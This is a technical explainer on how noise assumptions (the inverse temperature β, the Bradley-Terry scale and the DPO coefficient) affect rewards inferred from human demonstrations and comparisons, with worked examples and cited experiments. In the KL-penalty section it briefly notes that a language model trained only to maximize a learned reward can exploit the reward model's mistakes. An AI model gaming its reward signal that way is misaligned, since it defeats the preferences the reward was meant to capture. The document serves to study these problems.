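The claim fails for a single choice between two options. Let the true reward gap between them be 1 and β = 1. The true reward then gives the better option a probability of 0.73, while a candidate reward with a gap of 2 gives it 0.88. The candidate therefore fits the demonstrator's choices better than the true reward does, and the same holds at every β above zero. At β = 0, all rewards fit equally well and the claim is trivially true.

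The proof starts from the fact that the true reward r* ranks the chosen option $c_h$ at least as high as any other option. It then concludes that

$$r^* \in \arg\max_r e^{\beta r(c_h)} = \arg\max_r P(c_h \mid r, \beta)$$

But the argument starts by comparing options under one reward and ends by comparing rewards for one option. Doubling every option's reward can raise $r(c_h)$ without changing the ranking of the options. The equality also omits the normalizing term, which depends on $r$, as Ramachandran and Amir's shortened formula does.

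Both steps become valid if every candidate reward assigns the same list of numbers to the options, differing only in the order. For the commuter, the candidates could be a gap of 1 in favor of A and a gap of 1 in favor of B. The normalizing term is then the same for all candidates, so the rewards that fit best are those that give the chosen option the highest number on the list, as the true reward does. If the person faces several choices, the candidates must share a list of numbers for each choice.

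Fixing the size of the reward is usually not enough to make the true reward fit errorless choices best. In the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues, which don't depend on the proof, each candidate is a list of rewards for four tile colors, scaled to have length 1. Suppose the true rewards are 0.8 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0 for the other two, and the person picks a red tile over a blue one. At β = 1, this choice has a probability of 0.55 under the true reward, but 0.80 under a reward of 0.71 for red and −0.71 for blue. Amin and Singh's rule, which sets the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, makes the true reward fit best with two options, but not always with three. If the true rewards are (1, 0.9, 0), the best option has a probability of 0.44 at β = 1, but under (1, 0, 0) it has a probability of 0.58.

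Restricting candidate rewards to length 1 can be enough for the true reward to fit best when there are many comparisons and the differences between the compared items are spread evenly in all directions. The normalizing terms then average out to the same number for every candidate. An analyst who chooses the comparisons could try to arrange this spread, but a person's everyday choices won't produce it.

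A weaker version of the claim holds without any restriction. If the person's choices are always uniquely best, scaling up the true reward brings the likelihood as close to 1 as we like, and so does scaling up any other reward that ranks the chosen options above all others.

### Very large β

Ghosal and colleagues show that, for fixed rewards, the softmax model approaches a deterministic one as β grows. In the limit, a single best option has probability 1, and if k options tie for best, each has probability 1/k.

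For the commuter who always takes route A, every positive gap then has a likelihood of 1, whether it is 0.001 or 1,000. The zero reward makes the routes tie, so its likelihood is still (1/2)¹⁰⁰. The record is therefore strong evidence against the zero reward, but it doesn't change the analyst's beliefs about how large the gap is if it is positive.

For the commuter with the 80–20 record, the zero reward again fits better than any fixed nonzero gap as β goes to infinity, because a tie still allows the mistakes that a fixed gap makes impossible in that limit. With the gap fixed at 1, the zero reward already fits better once β exceeds 3.28. It does not become the better fit if the gap can shrink as β grows, because βg can then stay at 1.39.

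The formulas that recover a reward from a policy also fail in the limit where the demonstrator never errs. In Cao and colleagues' term λ log π(a|s), λ goes to zero and the logarithm goes to minus infinity for any action the demonstrator never takes, so the policy no longer determines the product. The analyst then has only Ng and Russell's inequalities, which the zero reward satisfies.

In practice, the gap becomes hard to estimate well before the error-free limit. With a gap of 1, the commuter makes a mistake about once in 150 trips at β = 5, once in 22,000 at β = 10 and once in 490 million at β = 20. In theory, the policy identifies the gap in all three cases if the analyst knows β, but at β = 20 nobody could collect enough trips. Similarly, the guarantee from Villin and colleagues requires more information as β grows, while a nearly error-free expert provides less per demonstration.

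Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that deterministic choices don't reveal whether a person strongly prefers an option or is only breaking a tie. Noisy choices do, if the same person compares the same options many times. When many people with different tastes each make only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues show that some loss is unavoidable. With rewards between 0 and 1, there are populations for which the best achievable average reward is at least

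$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

times what a given method achieves, even with unlimited data. This factor is 1.08 at β = 1 and 5.0 at β = 10, so the guarantee gets worse as people make fewer mistakes.

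## What does the Bradley-Terry scale assume about the people who compare?

Developers of language models infer rewards from noisy choices on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another Cyril Ramaphosa, and the user prefers the second answer. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores any response to any prompt. They then train the language model to give responses with high scores.

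The usual choice rule is the Bradley-Terry model with its noise scale set to 1. The unit of reward then depends on how noisy the judges are, so careless judges produce smaller scores than careful judges who want the same things.

### Fitting a reward model

The reward model is usually a language model itself. As Liu and colleagues describe, developers take a pretrained model, remove its output layer and add a layer that gives a single number. In the simplest version, the network turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of features (4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the reward r(x, y) is a weighted sum of these. Training minimizes the average, over all comparisons, of

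$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, $y_w$ is the response that the judge preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. With fixed features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two lists.

A zero reward gives both responses in every pair the same score, so it predicts 50% for each pair and has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693, whatever the judges chose. A reward that depends only on the prompt has the same loss for the same reason.

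We can estimate how far below 0.693 the loss can fall from how often labelers agree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that screened labelers in one instruction-following project agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Suppose that labelers judge independently and favor the better response with the same probability p on every pair. Two of them then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. The lowest possible average loss on new comparisons is then 0.446. Over 1,000 comparisons, the log-likelihoods of the best reward and the zero reward differ by about 247, so RLHF data can easily rule out the zero reward.

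Some of this disagreement may not be due to carelessness. The survey also reports that even the researchers on a summarization project agreed only 73% of the time. Some judges may have different tastes, which is a separate problem from noise. The calculations below assume that all judges want the same things and differ only in how reliably they choose them.

### What one unit of reward means

With the noise scale s written out, the model is

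$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{s}\right)$$

so s is 1/β, where β is the inverse temperature. The formula follows if a judge perceives each response's reward with a random error and picks whichever seems higher. The errors must be independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. With s = 1, the difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of 1.81. Two responses whose rewards differ by 1.81 are therefore one standard deviation of the judges' error apart.

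*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) points out that doubling the noise scale has the same effect as halving every difference in reward. If judges pick the better item of a pair 90% of the time, doubling their noise lowers that to 75%. An analyst who assumes a noise scale of s = 1 in both cases infers a reward gap of log 9, or 2.20, from the first set of labels and log 3, or 1.10, from the second. The judges might have wanted the same things both times but been tired or in a hurry the second time.

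The second set of labels fits equally well if the judges were as careful as before but the two responses were half as far apart in quality.

The size of the gap also depends on the assumed shape of the errors. If the difference between the two errors is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a 90% preference implies a gap of 1.28 instead of 2.20. Doubling the standard deviation with the gap fixed then lowers the preference from 90% to 74%.

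Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how noisier labels affect a method that uses comparisons to learn a correction to a rough, hand-written reward. In a small simulated grid, they generated labels with different noise scales while keeping the method's assumed scale at 1. Raising the true scale to 1.1 did no harm, but doubling it made the resulting policies worse.

There are two possible reasons, which the experiment doesn't separate. First, for a pair that judges got right 90% of the time, doubling the noise roughly halves the information each label gives about the gap. Second, the hand-written reward has a fixed size, so labels that imply half-sized differences conflict with it even where it is correct.

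### Random answers and flipped labels

Early work on learning rewards from comparisons already departed from the plain formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare video clips of one to two seconds showing simulated robots and Atari games. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference is. For a reward difference d and s = 1, the probability of the preferred answer becomes

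$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$$

and can never exceed 95%. A pair that people judge correctly 90% of the time now has a gap of 2.83 instead of 2.20, and a pair at 95% has no finite gap. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues don't say how they chose 10%, and estimates the rate from data instead.

Comparisons can provide evidence about the rate of random answers, but not about s. Suppose judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. Under the plain model, the two gaps add up to log 9, so judges should prefer A to C 90% of the time, whatever s is. With 10% random answers, the prediction is 88%. About 2,500 comparisons of each pair would put these two predictions two standard errors apart. The test requires the remaining errors to have exactly the assumed distribution, since the prediction would be 91% if errors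 were normally distributed.

A 10% chance of a random answer has the same effect as flipping 5% of the labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) studies flipped labels in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper starts from the fact that the best-fitting reward gap is the log-odds of the observed labels, so flipped labels change the gap. The table compares flipping with a doubled noise scale.

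| Correct labels at s = 1 | With s = 2 | With 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 56% |
| 90% | 75% | 74% |
| 99% | 91% | 79% |

The two kinds of noise look almost the same at 90%, but doubling s halves every gap, while flipping labels divides the three gaps by 1.7, 2.1 and 3.4. Flipping therefore makes strong preferences look much closer to weak ones, and rescaling the rewards can't undo this.

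Qu and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, giving training examples the right weights cancels the shift. Those weights depend on how often the labels would have been correct without flipping, which the developer doesn't know. Their practical method learns weights that keep the model's preferences stable when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. It did better than several alternatives on summarization and dialogue, especially at medium and high noise rates. In these tests they flipped labels at random, the kind of noise their theory describes.

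### From scores to a trained model

Training a language model π only to maximize the learned reward can lead it to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it was before this stage. For each prompt, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

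The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The KL coefficient λ sets the price of moving. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

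$$\lambda \log Z(x) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π*.

The optimum depends on the reward and λ only through r/λ, so the size of the reward now affects behavior. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and λ = 0.5. Dividing the reward gap by 0.5 doubles it, which squares the judges' odds. If judges prefer the better answer 90% of the time, their odds are 9 to 1, and the trained model gives that answer with odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time. If they prefer it 75% of the time, their odds are 3 to 1, and the trained model gives it 90% of the time.

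| λ | Better answer, labels at 90% | Better answer, labels at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 99.98% | 98.8% |

If every judge becomes twice as noisy, halving λ gives the same trained model as before. A developer who chooses λ by testing the finished model, or by targeting a certain KL divergence, makes this correction without knowing s. But copying λ from a project with more careful judges will produce a model that stays closer to its reference.

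*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that reducing λ also makes errors in the reward matter more. If the inferred gap between two answers is wrong by 0.1, the model's odds are wrong by a factor of 1.2 at λ = 0.5 and 7.4 at λ = 0.05. When judges are noisy, a developer needs a small λ to bring out the real preferences, but estimation errors then tend to be larger relative to the inferred rewards, and the small λ amplifies them too.

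*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a lower bound for reward optimization with a limited number of comparisons. With Bradley-Terry labels, the bound depends on the noise scale divided by the variation in the true rewards, so the unit of reward cancels.

### When some judges are noisier than others

Suppose judges have s = 1 when they compare answers about recipes and s = 2 when they compare answers about contracts, because contracts are harder to read. In both cases the better answer is truly better by 2.20. The judges pick it 90% of the time for recipes and 75% of the time for contracts.

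No single λ makes the model equally likely to give the better answer on both topics, because the log-odds for recipes are always twice those for contracts. At λ = 0.5, the model gives the better recipe 98.8% of the time and the better contract answer 90% of the time. Lowering λ to 0.25 raises recipes to 99.98% and contracts to 98.8%.

The developer could use a smaller λ for contracts, but this would be a mistake if the contract answers really were closer in quality. In that case 90% would be the right result at λ = 0.5.

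Fitting one noise scale to judges whose scales differ can reverse a ranking. Suppose a prompt has three answers, where A is better than B by 1 and C is better than B by 1.5. Careful judges (s = 1) compare A with B and prefer A 73% of the time. Hurried judges (s = 2) compare C with B and prefer C 68% of the time. Fitting all the comparisons with s = 1 gives rewards of 1 for A, 0.75 for C and 0 for B, which wrongly ranks A above C.

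If the reference model gives A and C equal probability, the trained model favors A at every λ. But in a direct comparison, both groups would choose C more often, the careful judges 62% of the time and the hurried ones 56%. Collecting some of these comparisons would reveal the problem, because they would contradict the fitted rewards.

### Normalizing and calibrating the scores

Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to have zero mean and a constant standard deviation, explaining that comparisons leave an added constant undetermined. But fixing the standard deviation also removes the effect of a common noise scale. If all the learned rewards are half as large because the judges were twice as noisy, normalization doubles them back to the same size.

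Normalization also enlarges rewards that should be small. If judges choose at random, the fitted scores differ from zero only through sampling error, and normalization scales that error up to the same standard deviation as any other reward. A reward of exactly zero can't be normalized because its standard deviation is zero.

The result also depends on which responses the developer includes. Four responses with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a standard deviation of 1.12, so neighbors are 0.89 apart after normalization. Adding a response with a score of −20 raises the standard deviation to 8.66 and reduces the gap between the original neighbors to 0.12. With λ unchanged, the trained model would distinguish much less sharply between the original four responses.

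Liu and colleagues say that in practice analysts either impose a normalization or use the reward model only for comparisons and rankings. Rankings are enough for picking the best of several responses, but not for training with a KL penalty, because the optimum then depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match people's choices, so that judges pick the favored response 75% of the time in the pairs where it predicts 75%. Calibration is a useful check, but it tests only r/s, the reward divided by the noise level. If one reward model is perfectly calibrated to careful judges and another to judges who are twice as noisy, the second will have rewards half as large. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that finding the noise level requires a calibration reward, which is a reward the analyst already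 knows.

Reward models often fail even the weaker test. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure in which the predicted probabilities drift toward 1, which separation can cause. The paper adds a KL penalty on the reward model to limit the growth of the reward gaps, so the weight of that penalty helps determine how large the gaps are.

*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), a paper on role-playing dialogue, criticizes Bradley-Terry training for treating every pair alike, whether one response is slightly better or far better, and proposes margins that adapt to the difference. A single label records only which response won, so the size of the margin has to come from some other source, such as the model's own estimates or the judges' response times.

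### One coefficient for two quantities

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to skip the reward model, known as DPO. It uses the optimum above in reverse. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we take their difference. Write Δ for what remains apart from λ:

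$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

This margin measures how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the other one. The reward gap is λΔ, and putting it into the Bradley-Terry model with noise scale s gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\frac{\lambda}{s}\,\Delta\right) = \sigma(b\Delta), \qquad b = \frac{\lambda}{s}$$

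Papers on DPO usually call this coefficient β. It is written b here because β already stands for the inverse temperature.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, stresses that the data can inform only the ratio b = λ/s, not λ and s separately. If 90% of labels favor one of two initially equally likely answers and b = 0.5, the best fit has Δ = log 9 / 0.5 = 4.39, which moves the answers' probabilities to 98.8% and 1.2%. This fit is optimal both for λ = 0.5 and careful judges (s = 1), with a reward gap of 2.20, and for λ = 1 and judges twice as noisy (s = 2), with a reward gap of 4.39.

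Developers often choose b by training with several values and keeping the one that gives the best model. This is reasonable, but the winning value doesn't measure how careful the annotators were. If 0.1 beats 0.2, the annotators may have been noisier than expected, or the developer may have wanted a weaker KL penalty.

### The coefficient also changes the step size

The DPO coefficient has another effect, which comes from the way training works. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(bΔ), and its derivative with respect to Δ is

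$$-b\,\sigma(-b\Delta)$$

Training starts at the reference model, where Δ = 0, so the implied reward is zero, the loss is log 2 and its derivative is −b/2. Halving b halves the first training step if the learning rate stays the same.

Kruzhilov tested this in a preprint from August 2026. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The training used stochastic gradient descent with b set to 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01, and five random seeds for each value. Across this twentyfold range, the initial gradients were proportional to b to within about 2%.

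b is usually interpreted as a KL coefficient, so a smaller value should let the model move farther from its reference. Lowering b from 0.01 to 0.002 did increase the final divergence, from 0.54 to 0.83 per token. But at the smallest values the gradients were so weak that the model stayed close to the reference.

Kruzhilov explains the pattern by assuming that training effectively stops once the size of the derivative falls below some threshold τ. Solving for the margin at that point gives

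$$\Delta = \frac{1}{b}\log\left(\frac{b}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If b is below 2τ, the derivative is too small at the start and the model never changes. The margin is largest when b is about 4.6τ and shrinks above that. With τ = 0.0006, roughly the value that Kruzhilov estimates, training stops at once for b below 0.0012. The formula gives a margin of 424 at b = 0.002 and 275 at b = 0.01, which Kruzhilov treats as upper limits that real margins don't reach. The estimate of τ comes from the same experiments, so the match in shape describes the results but doesn't test the formula independently.

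Many developers won't notice this effect because they use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. With AdamW, the factor b nearly cancels when it is between 0.01 and 0.2, which Kruzhilov gives as the standard range. But in AdamW runs on another dataset, UltraFeedback, the model hardly changed when b was a millionth or less.

Kruzhilov removes b's effect on step size by dividing the loss by b, which makes the derivative −1/2 at the start for every b and leaves the best-fitting model unchanged. But b is still λ/s in the new loss, so the developer still can't separate the KL coefficient from the annotators' noise. Changing the optimizer or learning rate can fix slow training, but it also provides no information about the annotators.

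The loss can also be misleading, because it depends only on the product bΔ. In DPO, a loss close to log 2 doesn't show that the model has learned nothing. With b = 0.001 and a margin of 100, the loss is 0.644, even though the model has changed its odds by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov compared a run with b = 0.01 against one with b = 0.02 and half the learning rate. The two runs had nearly identical validation losses, but their divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about 3. Their length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, differed by about 14 percentage points.

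These experiments used models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights, so the effects may be larger or smaller in other setups. The factor b in the derivative follows from the loss, so it applies to any model.

The two effects also matter when developers give each comparison its own coefficient. In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that a single coefficient treats all pairs as equally informative, although some concern dangerous advice and others only style. They had three language models rate nearly 60,000 pairs for the size of the difference and confidence in the label. Each pair then got a coefficient between 0.03 and 0.3, with the highest values for large differences and confident labels. This improved the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score over that of a tuned single coefficient for two of the four models they trained.

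He and colleagues describe a larger coefficient as enforcing a stronger update, which seems to contradict its interpretation as a KL coefficient, but both descriptions can be right at different stages. At the start, a pair with b = 0.3 pushes the model ten times as hard as a pair with b = 0.03. AdamW doesn't remove this difference because it rescales the combined gradient, not each pair's share. Once both margins reach 20, the pair with b = 0.03 pushes about 14 times as hard as the pair with b = 0.3.

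Their formula also combines the two quantities that comparisons fail to separate. It multiplies the size of the difference by the confidence, each rated from 0 to 1, and sets

$$b = 0.03 + 0.27 \times \text{size} \times \text{confidence}$$

A large difference with a doubtful label (size 0.9, confidence 0.4) gets the same coefficient, 0.127, as a small difference with a reliable label (size 0.4, confidence 0.9), although He and colleagues collected separate ratings for size and confidence.

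## When does a wrong temperature lead to a wrong decision?

Suppose the commuter has an inverse temperature of β and the analyst assumes a different value, $\hat\beta$. The record fixes only the product of inverse temperature and reward, so with enough data the analyst recovers

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}\,R$$

apart from changes such as shaping that don't affect behavior. If β is 1 and the analyst assumes 5, the inferred gap between the routes is 0.28 instead of 1.39. This error does no harm if the analyst only wants to know which route the commuter prefers, because the answer is route A either way.

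The same holds for longer plans, because a rescaled reward ranks all policies in the same order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats a wrong β in the Boltzmann-rational model as an error that does not change the ranking.

This result holds only if the demonstrator follows the softmax rule with a single β and the analyst has enough data to fit the reward, puts no limit on its size, and uses it only to rank policies or pick the best one. If any of these conditions fails, a wrong β can lead to a wrong decision.

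### Decisions that depend on size

A program that plans with an entropy bonus chooses better options more often, but not always. If it uses a fixed inverse temperature of 1, it takes route A 80% of the time when the inferred gap is 1.39 and 57% of the time when the gap is 0.28. As before, the error cancels if the program plans with the same $\hat\beta$ that the analyst used for inference.

Size also matters when an analyst adds rewards together. Suppose Ana would gain 1 from Italian food over Thai, and Ben would gain 0.8 from Thai over Italian. Italian is better for the two of them together by 0.2. But if Ana's β is 1, Ben's is 2 and the analyst assumes 1 for both, Ben's inferred gain is 1.6 and the analyst orders Thai. If both had a β of 2, both inferred gains would double and the analyst would still order Italian. An error shared by everyone can change the decision only when the sum includes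 something with a known size, such as a price.

The assumed β can also change how soon a program acts. Suppose a program is told that one of two options has a reward exactly 1 higher than the other, but not which one. It has a person choose between them until it calculates at least a 95% probability that one option is better, then acts. The person's β is 1, so they pick the better option 73% of the time.

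| Assumed β | Lead needed before acting | Average number of questions | Chance of acting wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 65 | Almost zero |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 27% |

After any given set of answers, all three programs' best guess is the option with more votes, but they assign different probabilities to that guess being right. Assuming too low a β wastes the person's time, while assuming too high a β leads to mistakes.

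When a robot learns from several kinds of feedback, a higher β for one kind also gives that kind more weight. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and even switching a robot off as softmax choices from different sets of options. The robot can then multiply their likelihoods to learn a single reward.

Jeon and colleagues also derive the softmax rule by assuming a person who settles for an expected reward within ε of the best available. β then depends on both the tolerance ε and the options. If a person accepts an average loss of 0.2, β is 1.39 when two options differ by 1 in reward, and 0.39 when they differ by 10. So a person with the same tolerance throughout can have different values of β for different kinds of feedback.

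### Five observations and a thousand candidates

Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong β most directly. They simulated people on a 10 × 10 grid of colored tiles and had a program compare 1,000 candidate rewards, each a vector of four color rewards with length 1. Moves had 10% noise, so an agent didn't always go where it intended.

The simulated people gave three types of feedback. In a demonstration, the person moves through the grid. In a comparison, the person chooses between two recorded paths. In an emergency stop, the person sees a robot's planned path and picks the step at which the robot should stop.

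For each type, the program saw only five pieces of feedback about the unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues compared three versions of it. One assumed β = 1, another used a β fitted to earlier feedback about known rewards, and the third received the true β. They scored each version by

$$\text{regret} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{inferred}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where each R is the true reward that a policy earns: the best policy for the inferred reward, a random policy, or the best policy for the true reward. A regret of 0 means that the program lost nothing, and 1 means that it did no better than chance.

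When people were much noisier than the default β = 1 implies, the default did far worse than the fitted β for all three types of feedback. The fitted β did about as well as the true one. When people were more careful than the default implies, the default, fitted and true β all led to similar regret.

A wrong β affects decisions here because every candidate reward has length 1. If the length could vary, a program with unlimited data would make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. With the length fixed, it can only change how the reward is divided among the colors.

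### Why overestimating β does more harm

With two options, raising $\hat\beta$ from zero can at most double the probability of a correct choice, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to its log-likelihood. But when $\hat\beta$ is large, a mistake that loses reward d lowers the log-likelihood by about $\hat\beta d$, which grows without limit as $\hat\beta$ increases.

Suppose a person makes five comparisons. Under the true reward, the options differ by 1 each time, and the person chooses the better option in four of the five. Under a rival reward, the options in every comparison are equally good, so each choice has probability one half, whatever $\hat\beta$ is. The table compares the two rewards.

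| Assumed β | Likelihood of the true reward divided by the rival's |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1/690 |

At $\hat\beta = 10$, one mistake outweighs four correct choices, so the program infers that the person is indifferent between the options. At $\hat\beta = 0.1$, it still ranks the true reward first, but only barely. As with the commuter's 80–20 record, the true preference would still rank first if the gap could shrink as $\hat\beta$ grew.

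Ghosal and colleagues give a similar explanation. They prove that the likelihood of a suboptimal choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-\hat\beta d}$. They also claim that the program always becomes more confident as $\hat\beta$ increases, but their proof covers only the two extremes. Suppose a person chooses A, and two equally likely candidate rewards put A ahead by 1 and by 5. The program gives the candidate with the larger gap a probability of 50% at $\hat\beta = 0$, 60% at $\hat\beta = 0.5$, and about 50% again at very large $\hat\beta$. The claim better describes cases where some candidates make the person's choice a mistake, because a large $\hat\beta$ then rules those candidates out.

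Another test supports the asymmetry. For demonstrators who cared too little about later rewards, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those of the fitted version, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

When the default β was too low, the squared error in the four color rewards was higher than with the fitted β, although regret was about the same. Ghosal and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward can leave behavior unchanged while increasing this error. Averaging over many plausible reward vectors may also add to the error, because the average of several vectors of length 1 is usually shorter than 1. A low $\hat\beta$ is therefore less of a problem for an analyst who needs the best policy than for one who needs the rewards themselves.

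### Where fitting β did not help

People also make systematic errors that no value of β describes exactly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three of them. Myopic demonstrators discounted the future too heavily, demonstrators with an extremal bias paid too much attention to the most intense moments, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. All three followed a softmax rule with β = 1 but applied it to distorted values.

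For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and the extremal bias. When both biases were present at a moderate level, average regret was 0.37 (standard error 0.12) with the default β, 0.11 (0.08) with the fitted β, and 0.05 (0.10) for a program that knew the exact biases. The gain from fitting is fairly clear, but the difference between the fitted β and exact knowledge of the biases is too small to distinguish from noise.

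Fitting β did not help with optimism. A commuter who likes both routes equally but wrongly believes that the bridge on route A never closes will take A more often. An analyst who knows the true closure rate will conclude that the commuter likes A for some other reason. Changing $\hat\beta$ changes the size of this wrongly inferred preference but can't remove it.

Ghosal and colleagues found that the best-fitting β for optimists varied more from one reward to another, so a value measured on known rewards poorly predicted the best value for an unknown one. They also found that when the optimism or pessimism was extreme, no candidate reward came close to explaining the behavior, and all fitted about equally badly.

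Even with a good fit, the program couldn't always identify the reward. For extremely myopic demonstrators, with a discount factor of 0.1, the best-fitting β was stable and the softmax model described the behavior well. But nearly all candidate rewards predicted that behavior equally well, so the program had little basis for choosing between them. The benefit of fitting β also depended on the type of feedback. It helped with myopic comparisons over a limited range, but made no significant difference for myopic emergency stops.

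### Choosing the next question

So far, the feedback was fixed in advance, and β affected only its interpretation. A program that chooses its own questions also uses β to predict which answer will be most informative.

Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low for both types of feedback. Demonstrations were more informative only when people were careful, even though a demonstrator picks one path out of many.

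They explain this with a small artificial example. A few options reveal a lot about the person's reward, and many others reveal little. A noisy demonstrator will often choose one of the uninformative options, while a comparison can offer just the two most revealing ones. But if the person could care about any of several things, a comparison may be about one that doesn't matter to them. In the example, demonstrations became the better choice once β exceeded about 1.

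In the next experiment, people were poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1), average at emergency stops (β = 1) and very good at comparisons (β = 10). Ghosal and colleagues supplied the true values for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both or for neither, and used β = 1 when they didn't supply the true values. The true values mattered most for choosing questions. With them, the program asked for comparisons. Interpreting the answers with β = 1 underestimates how reliable they are, which does little harm.

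When the default β was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, correcting β for interpreting answers this time helped more than correcting it for choosing questions. Even with the wrong β, the program requested mainly demonstrations, which was reasonable, but it treated the answers as far more reliable than they were. Because a wrong β can affect either step, an analyst can't tell which correction will help more without some idea of how reliable each type of feedback is.

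### Seven people and 35 tests

Ghosal and colleagues also tried their method on seven people. Each person saw five reward functions on the screen and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers made the demonstrations hard by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and saw how long each path spent on each color.

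The program fitted β to a person's feedback on four of the rewards and then inferred the fifth, which gave 35 tests. The fitted β did better than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the program chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). For comparisons alone, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34), which makes sense because people made few mistakes.

The 35 tests came from seven people, and each person's tests shared most of their data. If the analysis treated the tests as independent, the p-values are too small. Everyone gave all their demonstrations before any comparisons, so practice may explain part of the difference between demonstrations and comparisons. The study still makes it plausible that a single β is a bad assumption when one task is hurried and the other is not. It is weaker evidence of how much harm a wrong β does when people pursue their own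 goals, because these people were following instructions.

The size of the harm may also depend on the setup. With four colors, five observations and rewards of length 1, the program has little data and cannot rescale the reward. The grid experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in which doubling the noise in the labels led to worse policies, also fixed part of the reward in advance. Neither experiment tests a large reward model whose scale is learned. Such a model might compensate for a wrong β that is the same for everyone, but it would still have trouble if some judges were much noisier than others.

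### An error that more demonstrations do not remove

Villin and colleagues bound the loss from a wrong β when the learner has an entropy bonus. Their learner plans with the same $\hat\beta$ that it used to infer the reward. With unlimited data, it recovers the true reward multiplied by $\beta/\hat\beta$ and copies the demonstrator's behavior exactly. The loss is the difference between this behavior and the best possible behavior, scored by the true reward plus $1/\hat\beta$ times entropy. It satisfies

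$$\text{loss} \le \left(\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta} - 1\right)^2 K$$

where K measures how sensitive the best policy is to a change in the size of the reward, in the environment where it is most sensitive. For a single choice between two options whose rewards differ by g,

$$K = \hat\beta\, g^2\, p(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\hat\beta g}}$$

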